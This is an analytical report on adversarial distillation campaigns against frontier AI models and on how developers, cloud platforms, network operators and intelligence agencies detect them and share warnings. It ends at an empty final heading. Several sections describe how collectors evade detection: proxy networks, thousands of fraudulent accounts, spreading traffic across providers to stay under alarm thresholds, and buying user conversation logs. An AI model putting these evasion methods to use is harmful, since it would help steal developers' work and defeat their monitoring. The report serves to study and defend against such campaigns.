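# How Fast Companies, Network Operators and Intelligence Agencies Act Together Against AI Theft Campaigns

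## What AI theft campaigns are and who can see them

An AI theft campaign is an organized, concealed effort to obtain another company's AI model or its abilities against that company's wishes. These campaigns target frontier models, the most capable available, which developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train at great cost and sell access to over the internet. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running such campaigns. The White House joined them in April, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models in three campaigns, which it described in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

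An attacker can target a model's outputs or its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. The methods have little in common and leave a defender very different amounts of time to respond.

### Taking the outputs

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. The builder of a weaker "student" model sends questions to a stronger "teacher", records the answers, and trains the student to answer similarly. Stanford's Alpaca was an early demonstration that this works, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The practice becomes contested when an outsider does it covertly and against the provider's terms. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, calls this adversarial distillation,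 and its issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns that the student may acquire the teacher's capabilities without its safety measures. Not everyone accepts the word "theft". The Chinese embassy called the American accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. OpenAI has pointed out that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination to using OpenAI's output to train his own company's models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

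Collectors want more than plain questions and answers. Anthropic found prompts that asked Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already completed. A student model can learn a method from that reasoning as well as a fact. Other prompts had Claude score answers against a list of criteria. Those scores can be used in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it scores. Collectors also had Claude write tens of thousands of new tasks.

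Each request in a distillation campaign looks like a customer's request, and the service answers it as designed, so no break-in is needed. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese company needs another way to get access. Resellers provide it through proxy networks, which are collections of relay computers or accounts that hide where requests come from. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

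A single prompt reveals little about whether it is part of a theft campaign. Anthropic's example prompt asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning, which thousands of honest users might also ask for. The campaign becomes visible only when tens of thousands of variations on that prompt arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill.

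### Taking the weights

Model weights hold the result of the whole training process. Training cost a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, according to figures cited by RAND (2024), a US research organization. Whoever copies the weights has the model itself, and the developer can neither restrict nor monitor what the thief does with it. The thief still needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, but RAND thinks the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture.

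RAND lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, in nine categories. They include unpatched software, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, break-ins, and employees who have been bribed, extorted or planted. The list also includes distillation, because RAND counts mimicry of the weights as a threat to them. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about a good deal, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so a company has a fair chance of noticing or stopping the transfer. If it misses the transfer, it may never learn of the theft, since an intruder can copy the file and leave the original unaltered, as SecurityWeek points out.

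The speed of joint action matters most for distillation, because a distillation campaign gathers its data gradually. If it is stopped halfway, the collector has roughly half of what it wanted, and the sooner it is stopped, the less the collector gets. Weight theft is over once the copy is complete, so a response a day later can limit further damage but cannot get the file back.

The techniques and design know-how behind a model are arguably a third target for theft. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that a company can gather its weights on secured servers, whereas know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. It can leak in a chat at a conference, so protecting it is more a matter of personnel and secrecy than of stopping hostile traffic.

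### Who sees what

The developer has the closest view of a distillation campaign. It can see the prompts, accounts, internet addresses, payment methods and metadata (the technical details attached to each request) on its own service. Anthropic used this information to notice that DeepSeek's accounts operated in sync and shared payment methods, and it traced some of them to individual researchers. A developer can also do the most in response, by closing accounts, demanding proof of identity, or quietly giving a suspected collector less useful answers. But it cannot see what the same people are asking a competitor's model. Anthropic learned about that activity only where industry partners confirmed that they had observed the same actors on their own platforms.

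Cloud platforms and resellers stand between the developer and many of its customers. They know who signed the contract, who pays, how much the customer uses and, if they offer several developers' models, how the customer moves between them. They can suspend the customer, but they cannot see what the models are being used for. Heavy use around the clock could come from a collector or from a large firm that has automated its customer service. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that behavioral rules can both flag legitimate customers and miss collectors. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It describes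 aggregators (resellers that offer many models through one interface) that automatically obscure details about the user. The developer then sees the aggregator instead of the customer, and the aggregator, which knows the customer best, may have little reason to share what it knows.

Network operators, such as telecom carriers and content-delivery networks, can see which addresses exchange data, how much, and when. An operator may see one relay connecting to several developers' services in the same hour, which no developer can see. It can block the relay or cut it off. But encryption normally hides the prompts, so the operator cannot tell requests for training data from requests for homework help. Addresses are also becoming less informative. Lawfare reports that Chinese hackers are moving in large numbers to botnets, networks of hijacked smart devices, so that hostile traffic comes from ordinary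 people's equipment. The report is about hackers, not AI companies, but a distiller could hide in the same way.

Intelligence agencies watch foreign companies and governments, and they may learn who ordered a campaign and what the data was for. For several Chinese companies, the September advisory names both the American models they queried and the model they trained with the results. For example, it links data from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Moonshot's Kimi-K2, which a developer could hardly establish from its own logs. Agencies can warn companies and name culprits in public, but they cannot close accounts, and they cannot see the accounts and prompts inside a private service unless a company hands over the records. Their view of intentions is also limited. The advisory says that the Chinese government "likely" knew, and SecureWorld notes that it presents no direct evidence of state direction.

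### Response time and its five stages

Response time is the time from a campaign's first hostile request to effective blocking. Nobody knows when that first request arrives that a campaign has begun, so investigators can only work out the response time afterwards, and often roughly. Response time has five stages.

Detection happens when one party notices something wrong on its own service. The agencies' warning signs include a new subscription that immediately jumps to its maximum usage and an account that runs day and night without the pauses of a human user, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*.

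Analysts use correlation to link separate sightings to one campaign. An analyst might find that forty suspicious accounts share two payment cards and send requests in the same timing pattern, then learn that the same cards were used on a cloud platform.

Legal clearance is the time lawyers take to decide whether the company may tell anyone. The cards belong to customers, the intended recipient may be a direct competitor, and a mistake could bring a lawsuit. The September advisory urges companies to share across the industry, but SecureWorld notes that it does not settle who would convene them or what legal protection they would need.

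Transmission is the step of sending the information. Anthropic, for instance, passes technical indicators to other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. This can take seconds if the two sides have a channel and a common format, and much longer if an employee first has to find out whom to call.

Action is what the recipients do in response to the warning, such as closing accounts, blocking addresses or degrading answers. The word "effective" in the definition matters because the first ban seldom ends a campaign. Anthropic found that a new account replaces each one it bans, and the three agencies describe software that automatically moves requests to another pathway when a provider blocks the current one. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Although MiniMax was changing targets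 rather than evading a block, its speed gives some idea of how quickly an operator can redirect traffic, and so how soon a warning can become outdated.

### Why the slowest stage sets the pace

When the stages follow one another, the response time is their sum, so it depends most on the longest stage. In a hypothetical campaign that sends 300,000 requests a day, detection takes two days, correlation four, legal clearance 21, transmission an hour and action one day. The response takes about 28 days, during which the collector gathers some 8.4 million exchanges. A faster messaging system would save at most an hour, while halving the legal clearance time would save ten and a half days and prevent the loss of more than three million exchanges.

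A collector can also lengthen the stages on purpose. The agencies write that the Chinese companies spread their operations over several providers, platforms and pathways "to avoid single-point detection". Suppose the same campaign uses 3,000 accounts, divided evenly among six platform providers (the developers, cloud platforms and resellers through which customers reach a model). Each provider sees 50,000 requests a day from 500 accounts. That is 100 requests per account, which a busy programmer's tools might well send. A provider could lower its alarm threshold, but it would then flag many of its best customers.

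The bigger effect is on correlation. Each provider may be able to link some of its own 500 accounts, but to find out that six clusters belong to one campaign, the providers have to compare notes, which requires legal clearance and a channel. The stages therefore no longer run in sequence, because correlation cannot finish until some clearance and transmission have taken place. Each provider that the collector adds also means that one more legal department has to agree.

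### Threat indicators and ISACs

In such cases, companies usually exchange threat indicators, which are technical traces of hostile activity, such as an internet address, an account pattern or a payment detail. For distillation campaigns, Help Net Security also lists domains, third-party services, query volumes and timing patterns. The recipient searches its own records for these traces. If one developer shares a payment card used by forty banned accounts, a second developer can search for the card and perhaps find twelve more accounts, without either company showing the other any prompts.

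Indicators expire because an operator can change addresses and cards. Blocking an address can also cut off innocent users, since proxy networks that mix distillation traffic with other customers' requests send both from the same addresses. A useful indicator therefore comes with context, such as when the sender saw it, how sure the sender is, and how far the recipient may share it. Security teams mark sharing limits with a set of labels called the Traffic Light Protocol. The three agencies marked their advisory TLP:CLEAR, which lets recipients share it without restriction.

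Context also requires a common vocabulary, which AI companies have only in part. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) puts model extraction first among eleven known types of attack on AI systems and matches it to entries in two standard catalogues, one from the US standards institute NIST and the other called MITRE ATLAS. The agencies used ATLAS terms to describe much of the Chinese companies' conduct. But SecureWorld counts four tactics in the advisory that have no ATLAS entry yet, including the automatic removal of metadata and the use of pooled premium accounts to get around regional restrictions.

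An Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC, is a membership body through which an industry exchanges threat indicators. Six providers exchanging indicators in pairs would need fifteen relationships, each with its own contacts and legal terms, but only six if they all went through one center. A member reports what it has seen, and the center's analysts check the report, compare it with others and send the result to the other members, often without naming the company that reported. Only the members close accounts or block traffic, each on its own systems. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) draws a similar distinction between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, and argues that a mechanism that confuses them will work badly.

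The agencies released their advisory on September 8, 2026. WaterISAC, the information-sharing center for the water sector, followed with a notice dated September 10, *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory was public and came with permission to share it, so WaterISAC did not need the kind of legal clearance that a developer needs before it passes on its customers' details.

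## The campaigns found at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 to 2026

By the time the agencies released that advisory, companies had been finding distillation campaigns for almost two years. The public record is detailed enough to reconstruct timelines for two cases. In one, Microsoft noticed suspicious traffic on OpenAI's service and told OpenAI. In the other, Anthropic found three campaigns against its models and published an account of them. Both timelines have gaps, and the most awkward is that neither account gives the date of the first hostile request.

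### Microsoft's tip and OpenAI's memo

In autumn 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, the interface through which developers pay to use its models. The researchers believed these people might have ties to DeepSeek, and Microsoft notified OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) cites people who asked for anonymity because the matter was confidential, and who dated the discovery only to "in the fall." Reuters' *Microsoft probing if DeepSeek-linked group improperly obtained OpenAI data, Bloomberg News reports* (2025) dates Bloomberg's first story to January 28, 2025, so the public learned of the activity between five weeks and four months after Microsoft did.

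Microsoft had good reason to look for theft from OpenAI and knew whom to contact there, because it was OpenAI's technology partner and largest investor and sells OpenAI's models through its cloud platform, Azure. Legal clearance was probably much easier to get than it would have been between competitors.

The two companies also seem to have acted early. They blocked suspicious accounts that same autumn, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek*, which drew on Bloomberg and the Financial Times. *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed on the record that it had worked with Microsoft to identify distillation attempts and had revoked the accounts' access. OpenAI declined to give details when asked for its evidence about DeepSeek.

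If those reports are right, the period from detection to the first bans lasted a few months at most. Working out who was behind the accounts took longer. On January 29, OpenAI was still "reviewing indications" that DeepSeek had distilled its models. By then DeepSeek had released V3 in December and R1 in January, and R1 rivaled OpenAI's best reasoning model, o1. Bloomberg later reported, in a story carried by Taipei Times (2026), that OpenAI and Microsoft opened their joint investigation shortly after R1 came out. If so, they banned accounts first and investigated the campaign only after a rival product had appeared. This order is plausible because a company can ban an account for breaking the terms of service without investigating what it has in common with others.

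No one has proven that the extracted data was used to train R1. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, but Nolan points out that o1's step-by-step answers may have been enough to help train a rival. She adds that OpenAI would struggle to prove what DeepSeek did without seeing DeepSeek's internal data.

OpenAI set out its case in a memo to the House Select Committee on China on February 12, 2026. Mahmood (2026) cites the memo under that date in written testimony to the committee, and FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) reports that OpenAI made it public the same day. The memo came 380 days after Bloomberg's first story and roughly 14 to 17 months after Microsoft's discovery.

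According to the memo, people using accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, including third-party routers that masked where requests came from. The News quotes another passage in which OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs from American models automatically. OpenAI also described networks of unauthorized resellers and said that distillation, mostly from China and occasionally from Russia, had continued and grown more sophisticated despite its attempts to crack down.

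Collectors therefore had more than a year to adapt after the first bans. In 2024, Microsoft's researchers could see large volumes of data leaving through OpenAI's own interface, whereas the memo describes traffic that reaches the models through intermediaries. A memo to Congress is also a slow form of warning, because its readers can hold hearings and pass laws but cannot close accounts or search logs.

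### Anthropic's three campaigns

On February 23, 2026, eleven days after OpenAI's memo, Anthropic published its post on DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The 16 million exchanges came through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and were divided very unevenly among the three companies.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after | What tied the campaign to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
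| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Tool use and coding in which the model carries out many steps by itself | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for almost four fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the best-known name, for less than one percent.

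Anthropic interpreted the synchronized timing of DeepSeek's accounts as load balancing, which spreads requests evenly across accounts so that more get through and no account stands out. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognize as a single operation because it used hundreds of accounts of different types and several access routes. It later focused on reconstructing Claude's reasoning.

Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. It makes no such claim about the other two campaigns, which suggests that it recognized them late. Even so, MiniMax's campaign was by far the largest of the three. Anthropic does not say in its post how long MiniMax went on collecting after Anthropic noticed. A developer may wait to act because a ban would alert the collector that it had been detected, and a few more days of watching may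 expose more of the pool.

Industry partners helped with attribution in some of the cases, but Anthropic does not name them, say which campaigns they confirmed, or say whether their information arrived before or after it found the campaigns itself. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long it took to correlate information across companies.

Anthropic also says little about the indicators it shared with other developers, cloud providers and authorities, and gives no dates or names. Its post includes an approximate example of a prompt, but no addresses, account identifiers or payment details that another company could search for. Rival developers have since begun to exchange findings through the Frontier Model Forum. On its own service, Anthropic built tools to detect coordinated accounts and tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes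 fraudsters had exploited most.

### One account and the whole pool

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account. If an account lasted a month, that is about 22 requests a day, and a programmer using an AI assistant could easily send more than that in a morning.

Anthropic's post does not give how long the accounts lasted, but the dates of a later campaign have been reported. In June 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba, the Chinese technology and e-commerce company, of the largest such campaign it had yet found. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reports that it ran from April 22 to June 5 and produced more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. That is about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day if every account ran throughout. Together the accounts averaged 640,000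 exchanges a day, but an account with average use would have stayed well below an alarm threshold of 100 requests a day.

Moonshot, however, sent 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 per account, five times the overall average. Anthropic says the campaign was hard to spot because the accounts were varied. Collectors can apparently avoid detection by using dissimilar accounts as well as by keeping each account's traffic low, and a defender who looks for only one of these methods will miss the other.

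The totals may also be too low. Anthropic says the proxy networks spread their traffic over its own API and third-party cloud platforms. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how Amazon's cloud handles requests in its own paper, also called *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). When a customer uses Claude there, the request goes to Amazon, which runs the model and can see the prompts. Amazon promises customers not to share their prompts or the answers with the model's developer, so Anthropic may see little or none of that part of a campaign.

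### MiniMax's 24-hour switch and the cost of a week

MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The technical change was probably small, since the name of the model is a single setting in an API request. But in that time the people in charge also had to notice the release, decide that they wanted the new model's answers, and change a very large operation to get them.

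Defenders who act together have to complete all five stages of a response in about the same amount of time. If one developer warns another on Monday that a collector is sending a certain kind of coding prompt to a particular model, half the traffic may no longer fit that description by Tuesday. A warning about the collector's payment cards or proxy network would stay useful longer, because MiniMax could switch the model it targets without changing either. Those customer details are also the most likely to be delayed by legal clearance.

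The stated volumes allow a rough estimate of how much a campaign extracts in each week that a response is delayed. Anthropic's post does not include the length of MiniMax's campaign, so the table below calculates its weekly rate for three possible lengths. The table also covers the Alibaba campaign, whose dates are known. It converts exchanges into tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes, using an assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange from Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

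| Campaign | Exchanges per week | Tokens per week |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, if it lasted 26 weeks | 500,000 | 5 to 12.5 billion |
| MiniMax, if it lasted 13 weeks | 1 million | 10 to 25 billion |
| MiniMax, if it lasted 6 weeks | 2.2 million | 22 to 54 billion |
| Alibaba, 45 days as reported | 4.5 million | 45 to 112 billion |

Developers can use such data for supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to imitate good answers. Datasets for that stage have held on the order of a million prompts, according to Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. By that measure, a week's delay let MiniMax collect one dataset, on the middle assumption, and let Alibaba collect more than four. Lambert's team used 20 billion tokens for this stage of its Olmo 3 model. The research group Epoch AI estimated 6.4 billion for DeepSeek's R1, a figure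 that CNAS cites. Alibaba's operators would have collected that much in a single day, even at the low end of Lambert's range.

During the 28-day response in the earlier hypothetical, a campaign running at Alibaba's rate would have made nearly 18 million exchanges, more than the three February campaigns combined.

But a week's delay does more harm at some points in a campaign than at others. Collectors have to filter what they gather, and the fourth million answers about coding probably improve a student model less than the first million. Lambert also notes that answers from a given teacher model sometimes make the student worse. The release of a new model makes collecting worthwhile again, which would explain MiniMax's hurry. Delay therefore does the most harm in the days after a release, when a developer's staff are presumably also at their busiest. The loss can also spread to other competitors,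 because once one Chinese developer has absorbed the gains, CNAS points out, others can freely distill from its model.

Publicity and new defenses did not stop the collecting. Alibaba's campaign began 58 days after Anthropic's post and was larger than all three earlier ones, although Anthropic may also have become better at counting. This time Anthropic told Congress quickly, writing to two leading members of the Senate Banking Committee on June 10, five days after the campaign ended, according to Cyber Security News (2026). In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covered operations that the company had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. ThePrint reports that these included distillation by seven China-based labs, among them Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Some of this may overlap with the February cases.

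Anthropic now blocks requests and bans accounts when it detects a campaign in progress, and its models summarize their reasoning so that the text is less useful for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The same article says collectors get around these measures by buying logs of legitimate users' conversations with Western models. The developer can't detect this on its own service because nobody sends a hostile request.

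### What others have checked

Nearly every number in these two cases comes from the companies that made the accusations. Microsoft declined to comment on the tip, so the timing of the tip comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence" against DeepSeek but did not describe any. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to reporters in 2025 or 2026. Anthropic's exchange counts come from its own records, and its post does not include the data an outsider would need to recount them.

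Later publications add less new evidence than their number suggests. CyberInsider reports that the September advisory dates DeepSeek's organized campaigns to late 2024, which fits the account of Microsoft's tip. According to CyberInsider, the advisory also repeats the story of MiniMax's switch, and CNAS repeats it too. The switch took place in traffic to Claude, so the figures of 24 hours and "nearly half" probably all come from Anthropic.

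In an independent study of the market for this access, CNAS scanned the internet for two programs that Chinese resellers use to manage pooled accounts, and found installations concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore. It also found that the leading seller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites had completed more than 50,000 transactions. These findings confirm that anyone in China could buy disguised access in bulk, but they do not show whether MiniMax or DeepSeek bought it, or what they did with the answers.

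Outsiders disagree most about how much the data helped. Lambert accepts Anthropic's counts and thinks that MiniMax and Moonshot collected enough to improve their models meaningfully, but he doubts that distillation was crucial to their abilities. He calls the likely effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. In his later article, he argues that distillation is becoming less important as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. CNAS replies, in effect, that well-funded companies in a highly competitive market would be unlikely to go to such trouble without some benefit.

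CNAS overstates the quantities, however, when it writes that the extracted tokens, even divided among the three companies, would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". On Lambert's assumptions, an equal third comes to 8 to 21 times R1's data, or about one order of magnitude. DeepSeek's actual share comes to at most 3.75 billion tokens, less than R1 used.

A direct test would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS estimates that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outside analysts have neither the original model nor the data.

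## Sharing between rival developers through the Frontier Model Forum

In 2024 OpenAI learned of a campaign from Microsoft, its investor and partner. A warning between OpenAI and Anthropic is harder to arrange because they compete for the same customers. The leading American developers have tried to arrange it through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members fund it through fees and supply its board, so the companies that would send and receive warnings also govern it.

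### The 2025 agreement

The members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, 20 months after the Forum's founding. The Forum had spent about a year working out with their experts and lawyers what they could share and under what legal protections, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Its earlier efforts were more modest, such as making sure that researchers at the other companies heard about several jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) that Anthropic had published.

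The agreement covers flaws such as jailbreaks, threats of unauthorized access or manipulation, and dangerous capabilities such as help with building weapons. A distillation campaign fits the definition of a threat, since the Forum's examples include threat actors and cyber-threat indicators. It fits the agreement's purpose less well, because the Forum wrote that the sharing was meant for risks to national security and public safety, and a copied model is primarily a commercial loss. However, the Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that distilled models' missing safeguards were a threat to critical infrastructure (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

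The members also restricted how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including threat detection and monitoring for unauthorized access, all for safety and security only. OpenAI could therefore search its logs for a payment card that Anthropic had reported, but presumably could not use the report to study Anthropic's customers.

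The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It does not mention distillation.

### What Bloomberg reported in April 2026

On April 6, 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation attempts that break their terms of service. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part and pointed to its February memo to Congress. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to the Hindustan Times reprint, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

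Some later accounts make the event sound more official than it was. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) describes an announcement of plans, including one to report Chinese efforts publicly. Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources and one company, described sharing that was already under way. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) reports that Chinese state media took the story as a sign of American "anxiety over China's rapid progress".

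The companies have said little about what they send each other. The Next Web describes the arrangement as modelled on threat sharing in cybersecurity. That would suggest that they share the usual threat indicators, but it is unclear whether they also share prompts.

When the exchange began is also unclear. Anthropic was already passing indicators to other developers by February, and *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes developers sharing them "on an ad hoc basis." The Forum exchange probably gave security teams a regular channel for contacts they already had. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are also parties to the 2025 agreement, but Bloomberg's report is about the other three members.

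### How one member's discovery helps another

Suppose developer A finds 500 accounts that belong to one collector. Its analysts list what the accounts share, such as relay addresses, two payment cards, the timing of requests and a prompt template. They remove anything that would identify honest customers and send the list to developer B, whose analysts search their own logs for matches. If the matching accounts also share something new, such as a sign-up date, B's analysts can use it to find more of the collector's accounts, including ones that match nothing on A's list.

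Most of the gain comes from having fewer accounts to examine. Suppose B has ten million accounts, including 500 hostile ones run by the collector. Its detection rule catches 80 percent of hostile accounts and wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand. If B runs the rule on every account, it flags 400 hostile accounts and about 10,000 honest ones, so reviewers clear 25 honest customers for every hostile account they find. If 1,000 of B's accounts have used the relay addresses on A's list, and 400 of those are hostile, running the same rule on that group flags 320 hostile accounts and perhaps one honest one.

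Real results would be worse, because honest people who use relays may also behave unusually. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, cautions that a relay's presence does not prove that every customer is distilling.

### Where the exchange still loses time

Someone at B has to review the matches because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, the common collection methods have harmless uses too. B's staff may also hesitate to ban a paying customer on a competitor's word. Review goes faster if A sends only strong indicators, and Meserole recommends prioritizing signal over volume. But A then needs more time to choose them, and the collector keeps collecting in the meantime.

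The two companies' records may not match up either. A developer that sells directly to users has their email addresses and sign-up details, while a developer whose customer comes through a cloud platform may have only the platform's label for that customer. Two developers could also hold records of the same payment card and find no match, because payment processors often replace the card number with a code that differs between merchants. The developers would need to agree on a common form for such data or ask the processor to compare it for them.

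A warning also does not oblige anyone to act. The agreement is voluntary and its full text is not public. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* could not determine how, "if at all," the members would enforce it. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum leaves real-time containment of an incident mainly to the affected developer's own technical, legal and security teams.

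Preparation can reduce the wait. The same brief recommends response plans, tested escalation procedures and relationships formed in advance. It also warns that information may not reach the people who need it when nobody is clearly responsible for receiving it.

### Why rivals waited

Bloomberg's report came 15 to 19 months after Microsoft noticed the suspicious traffic at OpenAI, and 374 days after the Forum announced the agreement. Drafting legal terms may explain some of the delay before the agreement, but in the year after it the members had a channel they could have used. Other motives must have played a part, though the companies have not explained their reasons and much of this is inference.

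Commercial secrecy is the easiest motive to document. The Frontier Model Forum writes that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear competitive disadvantage, legal liability or penalties from regulators. A detailed warning can reveal a lot about its sender. A list of the prompts that collectors repeat most often shows which of a model's skills they value, and an account of how the sender caught them shows what its monitoring can and cannot detect. Relay addresses reveal much less, so rivals are likely to share them sooner than prompts, even though prompts may be better evidence that several clusters of accounts belong to one campaign.

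Embarrassment is harder to document because companies have little reason to admit it. A developer that reports thousands of fraudulent accounts also reveals that its identity checks failed thousands of times. Sharing the report confidentially makes that admission less embarrassing. The commenter quoted above, writing about safety research, expected legal and communications staff to approve sharing it with other developers more readily than publishing it. The same should be true of reports of security failures.

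Free-riding is another obstacle to sharing. Suppose that each warning requires one unit of staff time and legal risk from its sender and saves the recipient five. In a single exchange, a company does best by receiving a warning and sending none. If the exchange continues, a company that stops sending saves one unit per round but loses five once its rivals cut it off, so it should keep sending. That works only if the rivals notice, and they cannot easily tell whether a silent member is withholding what it knows or has found nothing. The company with the best detection also contributes more than it receives.

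Companies were also unsure what they could legally share, and that doubt continued after the exchange began. FDD thinks antitrust law made developers cautious about sharing, particularly when it came to user data and information used to set prices. Two months after Bloomberg's report, Meserole was still asking for guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and added in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable."

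Rival developers have a reason to help each other when they face the same adversary. If a Chinese company trains a cheap model on Gemini's answers, the model can take customers from OpenAI as well as from Google, so OpenAI benefits when Google stops the collection. According to an anonymous source in the Hindustan Times reprint, US officials estimate that this costs American developers billions of dollars in annual profit, but the figure is hard to assess without a published method. On the other hand, a collector that Google shuts out may turn to OpenAI, and a developer that cares mainly about its lead over the other American companies might prefer that they stay exposed. But the NSA, CISA and FBI describe Chinese companies trying to collect the best capabilities of each American model, so a developer that kept quiet would still be a target.

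The timing fits this explanation. OpenAI and Google both published accounts of distillation on February 12, 2026, and Anthropic followed eleven days later. By then each of the three knew that the others were victims too, and had little left to hide about its own case. The exchange became public six weeks after Anthropic's post. This doesn't prove that the shared threat outweighed the older fears, but the 2025 agreement was already in place, and Meserole's testimony suggests that the legal doubt remained.

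Sharing also has fewer drawbacks than some of the alternatives. In written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) warned that some defenses against distillation could make American companies less competitive. She favored measures that also help against other threats, such as sharing threat intelligence.

### Who is outside the arrangement

The Forum's entry requirements exclude most of the companies that a campaign passes through. A 2024 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires members to show that they can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. Members must also publish guidelines for managing the models' risks, show that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and support the Forum financially for at least three years. The Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least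 12 months, a standard that few small developers could meet.

At least one large target, xAI, is also not among the Forum's six members. The September advisory lists its model Grok among those that Chinese companies queried. If a collector spreads its requests over Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, the Forum's channel can connect the requests to the first three, but linking them to the Grok requests depends on someone at a member company calling xAI.

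Forum members Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run large cloud platforms, and Microsoft was in that position when it tipped off OpenAI. But a warning shared through the Forum may not reach the employees who hold a cloud customer's billing records, since they may work far from the colleagues who handle Forum matters. Other cloud companies are not members, and IAPS argues that smaller cloud platforms, model providers and resellers lack the expertise to set up effective defenses.

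Some resellers profit from the traffic that the exchange is meant to stop. IAPS notes that commercial proxy services earn more revenue as they sell more access. A developer that sent such a reseller a list of suspicious accounts might warn the collector. But leaving out all resellers also leaves out the honest ones, who know their customers best. No network operator belongs to the Forum as a carrier of traffic either. Members can report a relay's address to each other and refuse its requests, but they need an operator's help to take the relay off the network.

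### Plans to widen it, and results so far

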